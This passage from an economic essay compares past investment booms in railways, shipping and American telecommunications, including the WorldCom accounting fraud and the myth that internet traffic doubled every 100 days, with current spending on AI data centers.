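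Doshchyn's evidence makes competition neglect a plausible but unproven explanation of shipping booms. The monthly data span decades but contain only a few complete cycles, one of them extreme. The Baltic Dry Index, a measure of freight rates, fell by 94% between May and December 2008, near the end of Greenwood and Hanson's sample. An unexpected recession can also leave the industry with too many ships even if owners ordered sensibly.

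### How far the comparison with AI goes

Railway companies wanted to keep rivals out, and shipowners may have misjudged how many others were ordering ships. Both problems can arise without quarterly reports, though the reports could make them worse or reduce them. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar companies that report on different schedules, as Kraft and colleagues did for American firms. Neither the railway nor the shipping research includes such a comparison.

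Quarterly reports might even reduce competition neglect in AI, because each hyperscaler has only a handful of large rivals and can read their capex and purchase commitments every three months. But this information may not be enough. Shipowners could buy data on new orders from Clarksons and still ordered too many ships, if Greenwood and Hanson are right.

A surplus of data centers might also do less damage than a surplus of ships. Cutting shipping rates doesn't create much more cargo, but cheaper computing may lead customers to use far more AI. Chips also age much faster than ships or railway lines, so an AI glut could clear sooner, but owners would have less time to earn their money back.

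That short life weakens a common defense of AI overbuilding, that the railway boom ruined investors but left Britain with railways. McCartney accepts that the larger network benefited society. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put the argument to Odlyzko, Turner and the historian William Quinn, who were less enthusiastic. Even if the railways were worth the losses, AI overbuilding may not be, because railways remained useful for generations and the servers that take most of the money in AI will not.

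The British railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s also don't show whether AI investment will be profitable, because they used the same technology in the same country and ended differently. By 1850 the later boom had roughly tripled the network, adding lines that ran through poorer territory and took traffic from the old ones. A comparable warning sign for AI would be falling rents at existing data centers as new ones open, even while total use of AI keeps growing.

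## American telecommunications, 1996 to 2002, compared with AI

American telephone and internet companies reported to shareholders every quarter in the late 1990s, but they still laid far more optical fiber than customers could use, and many went bankrupt. WorldCom, one of the largest, also fraudulently overstated its capital expenditure to protect its quarterly profit. Whether quarterly pressure makes companies build more is a separate question from whether it makes them overstate how much they have built.

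### A new law and a false statistic

Until 1996, one company provided local telephone service in most American towns. The Telecommunications Act of that year opened local markets to competitors and made the established companies rent them parts of their networks. It let the established companies offer long-distance service once they had opened their markets. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and argue that neither makes sense without the changes in law and technology.

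At a hearing in July 2002, Senator John McCain blamed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he had opposed, for part of the damage. But the worst surplus was in long-distance fiber, and competitors had been free to build long-distance networks since the 1980s.

Overestimating demand probably did more harm. Executives, analysts and officials repeatedly said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate of more than twelvefold a year. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, traces the claim to UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. The software company Inktomi took the figure from UUNet's chief scientist for a 1997 paper, and the Commerce Department repeated it in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source.

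Internet traffic did grow about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly prices brought the public online, but from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. UUNet's executives mostly used their figure to describe the capacity of the company's own network, not internet traffic, according to *off-topic*, a post by Odlyzko (2010) to a mailing list for network engineers.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that anyone could have checked the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown about 17-million-fold. That is enough for each of 500 million users to receive 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, when most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000. Yet when James Crowe, the head of the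 fiber company Level 3, presented third-quarter results to analysts in 2000, he still cited the claim as proof that the supply of fiber could not keep up with demand.

### Five hundred times the capacity, four times the demand

Internet traffic was a small part of what long-distance networks carried in 1997. The shares and growth rates below come from Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, and the last column shows four years of growth at each rate.

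| Use of long-distance networks | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at the end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **399** |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

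Capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years. Companies increased the miles of fiber fivefold, and new equipment increased each fiber's capacity 100-fold by sending many colors of light through it at once. A company that believed the UUNet figure could still expect a shortage despite this growth.

Most of the surplus came from better equipment, which let each fiber carry more. If each fiber had carried no more in 2001 than in 1997, five times the fiber would have met four times the demand with little to spare. Companies that planned their routes around an imaginary growth rate also failed to allow for how much more traffic each route would soon be able to carry.

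More than a dozen companies built national networks, each hoping to win a large share of the same traffic. Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in 2002 that they had built "nearly identical networks" (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*).

By 2002 customers were using only 2.7% of the installed fiber, according to an estimate from the research firm TeleGeography that Dreazen cites. This figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is expensive and adding strands to a cable is cheap, so a sensible builder lays more fiber than it needs. The fall in the price of transmission capacity, which averaged 65% in each of two years, is better evidence of a glut. At that rate, a company whose traffic doubled every year would still have lost 30% of its revenue each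 year.

### Borrowing, vendor loans and collapse

At its peak the industry invested about 1.5% of American GDP a year, by Wachter and Wachter's estimate, or roughly $150 billion at 2000 GDP. McCain quoted a newspaper's claim that the 1996 Act had led to more than $2 trillion of investment. Six years at the peak rate would total less than half that, so the $2 trillion presumably includes takeovers or networks abroad.

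Telecommunications companies borrowed much of the money, and by 2002 the industry owed nearly $1 trillion by some estimates. Some of the loans came from equipment makers, which lent customers the money to buy their products. Under this practice, called vendor financing, the equipment maker records the sale, then takes a loss later if the customer can't repay.

By September 2000, Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had agreed to lend its customers up to about $6.7 billion, according to the annual report quoted in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. Its Canadian competitor Nortel had committed $4.1 billion at the end of that year, and Cisco had $2 billion available in 2001 (eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*). Together, these sums were less than a tenth of one year's investment at the peak, so even if customers had borrowed all of it, loans from the three companies would explain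 only a small part of the boom.

Loans to customers are still some of the best evidence that pressure from investors led to real construction, because customers used them to buy equipment they might not otherwise have bought. Martina Hund-Mejean, who arrived at Lucent as treasurer in 2000, found that the sales staff had been ignoring warnings about customers' credit. Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that Lucent lent to weak customers to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates Wall Street liked. The company used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2000. Hund-Mejean was a newcomer describing her predecessors' mistakes, but the SEC later described similar behavior. It accused Lucent of a $1.1 billion accounting fraud and alleged that employees had offered customers undisclosed credits and side deals in at least ten transactions, partly to meet internal sales targets.

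When customers failed, their equipment was worth little. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt in 2000. The highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over its 2001 and 2002 financial years. Its yearly revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006 (Lazonick and March, in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*), partly because it split off two divisions.

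Powell told the Senate that nearly 500,000 Americans across the industry had lost their jobs and shareholders had lost about $2 trillion in two years. Global Crossing, 360networks, XO and many other network companies filed for bankruptcy. The decline began well before anyone exposed WorldCom's accounts. By the day before the news, the company's shares had already fallen from more than $60 to around $1.

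### How WorldCom turned costs into investment

WorldCom was America's second-largest long-distance company. It grew by buying other companies with its own shares, until antitrust objections stopped its merger with Sprint in 2000. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, kept promising investors double-digit growth.

In *Report of Investigation* (2003), Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers explain what happened next. They joined WorldCom's board after the scandal broke and had access to the company's records, but Ebbers and his finance chief, Scott Sullivan, did not give them interviews.

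WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks. During the boom its engineers worried about running out of capacity, so the company signed long leases at fixed prices. Traffic then grew more slowly than expected, and heavy termination penalties made the leases hard to end. By early 2001 line costs were about 50% of revenue, but WorldCom had been reporting about 42%.

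That 42% was already partly false, because WorldCom had improperly drawn on accruals to reduce its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000. Accruals are sums a company sets aside for bills it expects to pay, and by the end of 2000 WorldCom had almost none left to draw on. In the summer of 2000, a manager had suggested recording the cost of WorldCom's unused capacity as an asset, but two senior accountants found no accounting rule that would allow it.

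On April 17, 2001, WorldCom's operating managers reported that they couldn't cut line costs enough to meet the target. Accountants acting on Sullivan's instructions then moved $544 million of line costs into an account for unfinished construction projects, and on April 26 the company announced that line costs had been 42% of revenue.

A fee for carrying this quarter's calls buys nothing that lasts beyond the quarter, so the whole fee must be deducted from this quarter's profit. WorldCom repeated the transfer in each of the next four quarters, moving about $3.5 billion in all. The table shows the effect on the second quarter of 2001.

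| Second quarter of 2001, $ million | As reported | With the $560 million charged as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Line costs | 3,730 | 4,290 |
| Profit before tax | 159 | −401 |
| Line costs recorded as assets | 560 | 0 |

Most of the $560 million would eventually have reduced profit as depreciation. Over ten years, for example, the charge would be $14 million a quarter. But WorldCom charged no depreciation until late August, because it had recorded the transfers as unfinished projects. WorldCom had new line costs the next quarter and needed another transfer to hide them. It moved $743 million in the third quarter and $841 million in the fourth. David Myers, the company's controller, later told its new auditors that the practice was difficult to stop once it had started.

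The transfers had an even larger effect on earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), a measure that many telecommunications investors preferred over profit. EBITDA leaves out depreciation, so a cost that WorldCom recorded as an asset never reduced it. The figures in WorldCom's (2002) announcement imply that it had overstated its 2001 EBITDA by 48%.

Free cash flow was much harder to falsify this way. The transfer raised both reported operating cash flow and reported capital expenditure by $560 million, so the difference between them stayed the same.

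WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the transfers in June 2002, and the company filed for bankruptcy in July. Investigators eventually found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries.

### Reported investment and real investment

WorldCom reported capital expenditure of $2.235 billion for the first quarter of 2001 but had spent only $1.691 billion. Pressure to report good earnings had led it to overstate its investment by about a third. An economist relying on company accounts from that quarter would have found that a company under heavy earnings pressure was investing more, but this would not have been evidence of more construction.

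The SEC alleged that WorldCom made the entries to keep its earnings in line with analysts' estimates. Accountants made them after each quarter ended and a few days before the results came out, so the quarterly timetable determined when they acted. Reporting only once a year might not have prevented the fraud, because WorldCom would still have had a loss to hide for 2001 as a whole. It reported a pre-tax profit of $2.4 billion that year when, by the SEC's estimate, it had lost about $660 million.

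Ebbers also had personal reasons to support the share price. He had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, and lenders could demand more money if the price fell. The board lent him hundreds of millions of dollars so that he wouldn't have to sell. The largest part of the fraud took place when his finances were most strained.

Investor pressure may have affected WorldCom's real commitments earlier. Employees told Beresford and colleagues that before 2000 the push for revenue had encouraged managers to spend whatever it took to win sales, even when a project's long-run cost exceeded its benefit. This pressure probably led to some of the leases that later ruined the company's margins. But the engineers' fear of running short would also have led to long leases, and the investigation doesn't separate the two motives.

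### Three booms side by side

| | British railways, 1840s | American telecommunications, 1996–2002 | AI infrastructure, 2023– |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spending as a share of GDP | 6.7% in 1847 | About 1.5% | 2.4% forecast for 2026 |
| Builders | Hundreds of schemes, but established companies did most of the expanding | More than a dozen national networks and many local newcomers | Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power |
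| Source of funds | Shareholders, paying in installments | Debt, new shares and loans from suppliers | Mostly profits from other businesses, with growing use of debt and new shares |
| Life of the assets | Decades for track | Decades for fiber, much less for the equipment attached to it | About six years for servers in company accounts, 7 to 40 for data centers |
| Use of new capacity | Thin traffic on many new lines | 2.7% of installed fiber in use in 2002 | Builders report shortages |
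| Reporting | Half-yearly meetings and dividends | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| What survived | Most of the lines that companies finished | Fiber and ducts, often under new owners | No bust so far |

The GDP shares are only roughly comparable. Wachter and Wachter divide the five hyperscalers' worldwide spending by U.S. GDP alone, and they warn that the result is approximate. If less than about 63% of the 2026 spending is in the United States, that part is still below the telecommunications peak. They estimate a share of 3.4% for 2027, which would pass that peak even if more than half of the money were spent abroad. The totals also include some spending unrelated to AI.

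AI spending is still a much smaller share of the economy than railway construction was, but Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of America's economic growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

The reporting row gives little support to either side of the argument about quarterly results, because companies overbuilt with half-yearly accounts in one case and quarterly accounts in the other. Quarterly reports failed to reveal the fiber glut in time because they covered what companies spent and earned but not how much traffic their networks carried. Most internet providers kept their traffic figures private, as hyperscalers now do with data on how heavily their chips are used.

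### Reasons to expect the same ending

*The AI investment race* describes AI as the latest in a series of investment booms, from canals and railways to the dotcom years, all driven by firms competing for a share of new revenue. The telecommunications boom adds three specific warnings to that argument.

A real shortage can still mislead companies about what to build. Internet traffic did grow tenfold a year until 1996, but builders assumed that this growth would last for years. Anthropic's revenue also grew about tenfold a year until early 2026, and growth like that is now leading companies to order capacity for 2028 and later.

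Orders from other companies in the same boom can also be mistaken for public demand. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at WorldCom, defended the 100-day figure by saying it honestly described what internet providers were asking for, but those providers were guessing about their future customers. Similarly, a large part of the cloud companies' unfilled orders comes from AI developers, whose customers can often leave at short notice. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the fall of 2026 while its suppliers were still building for it.

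Finally, better technology can create a surplus even if companies forecast demand correctly. New chips and more efficient software could reduce the number of machines needed for a given amount of AI work, just as better equipment reduced the amount of fiber needed to carry a given amount of data.

### Reasons to expect a different one

Telecommunications executives also reported shortages, so the hyperscalers' statements are weak evidence by themselves. Prices are better evidence. In 2000 Crowe predicted a fiber shortage just as the price of capacity began to fall by 65% a year, and most of the installed fiber never had a customer. AI companies, by contrast, are paying more for chips that already exist. Rents for the H100 recovered in early 2026, and Anthropic had to pay extra for computing at short notice.

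AI customers may also be better able to use extra capacity when it arrives. Odlyzko studied a link between Switzerland and the United States whose operator tripled its capacity at the end of 1998. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88% a year. People at home couldn't have used much more long-distance capacity because their modems were too slow. A business that already uses an AI model can give it more work right away if the work is worth the price.

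The other large difference is the builders' finances. Many of the new fiber companies had no business apart from their networks, so falling prices left them with no way to repay their debts. Hyperscalers can draw on profits from advertising, software and retail. Telecommunications share prices offer some evidence that income from an established business reduces losses but does not prevent them. By late July 2002, shares in long-distance companies had lost 68% of their value since the start of the year, while those of the established local telephone companies, which still had millions of paying households, had lost nearly 40%.

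The protection is also weaker for Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI, which depend more on lenders or investors and so look more like the fiber companies than Microsoft does.

### What idle capacity is worth later

Fiber could sit unused until demand grew. About 2.7% of it was in use, so traffic would have had to grow about 37-fold to fill it all. That would have taken a little over five years if traffic doubled every year, and almost eleven at 40% a year, the rate that Cerf thought possible for 2003. Both figures ignore further improvements in equipment, which would have made the wait longer. Much of the fiber may never have carried anything, because better fiber came on the market, but companies could pull the new fiber through ducts they had already buried.

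The original owners gained little from this. Caslon reports an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers between 2000 and 2004 for about $4 billion. The buyers could profit at prices that would have ruined the networks' builders, and customers got cheap capacity for years.

An idle server loses much of its value while its owner waits for demand. If AI demand took eleven years to catch up with supply, the servers bought in 2026 would be close to the end of a second six-year accounting life. Their owners would still have the buildings, cooling and power connections.

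If hyperscalers stopped buying servers and retired their present stock evenly over six years, half of it would be gone in three years. Fiber companies got no such relief from oversupply, because their competitors' cables stayed in the ground and kept prices low even after the competitors went bankrupt.
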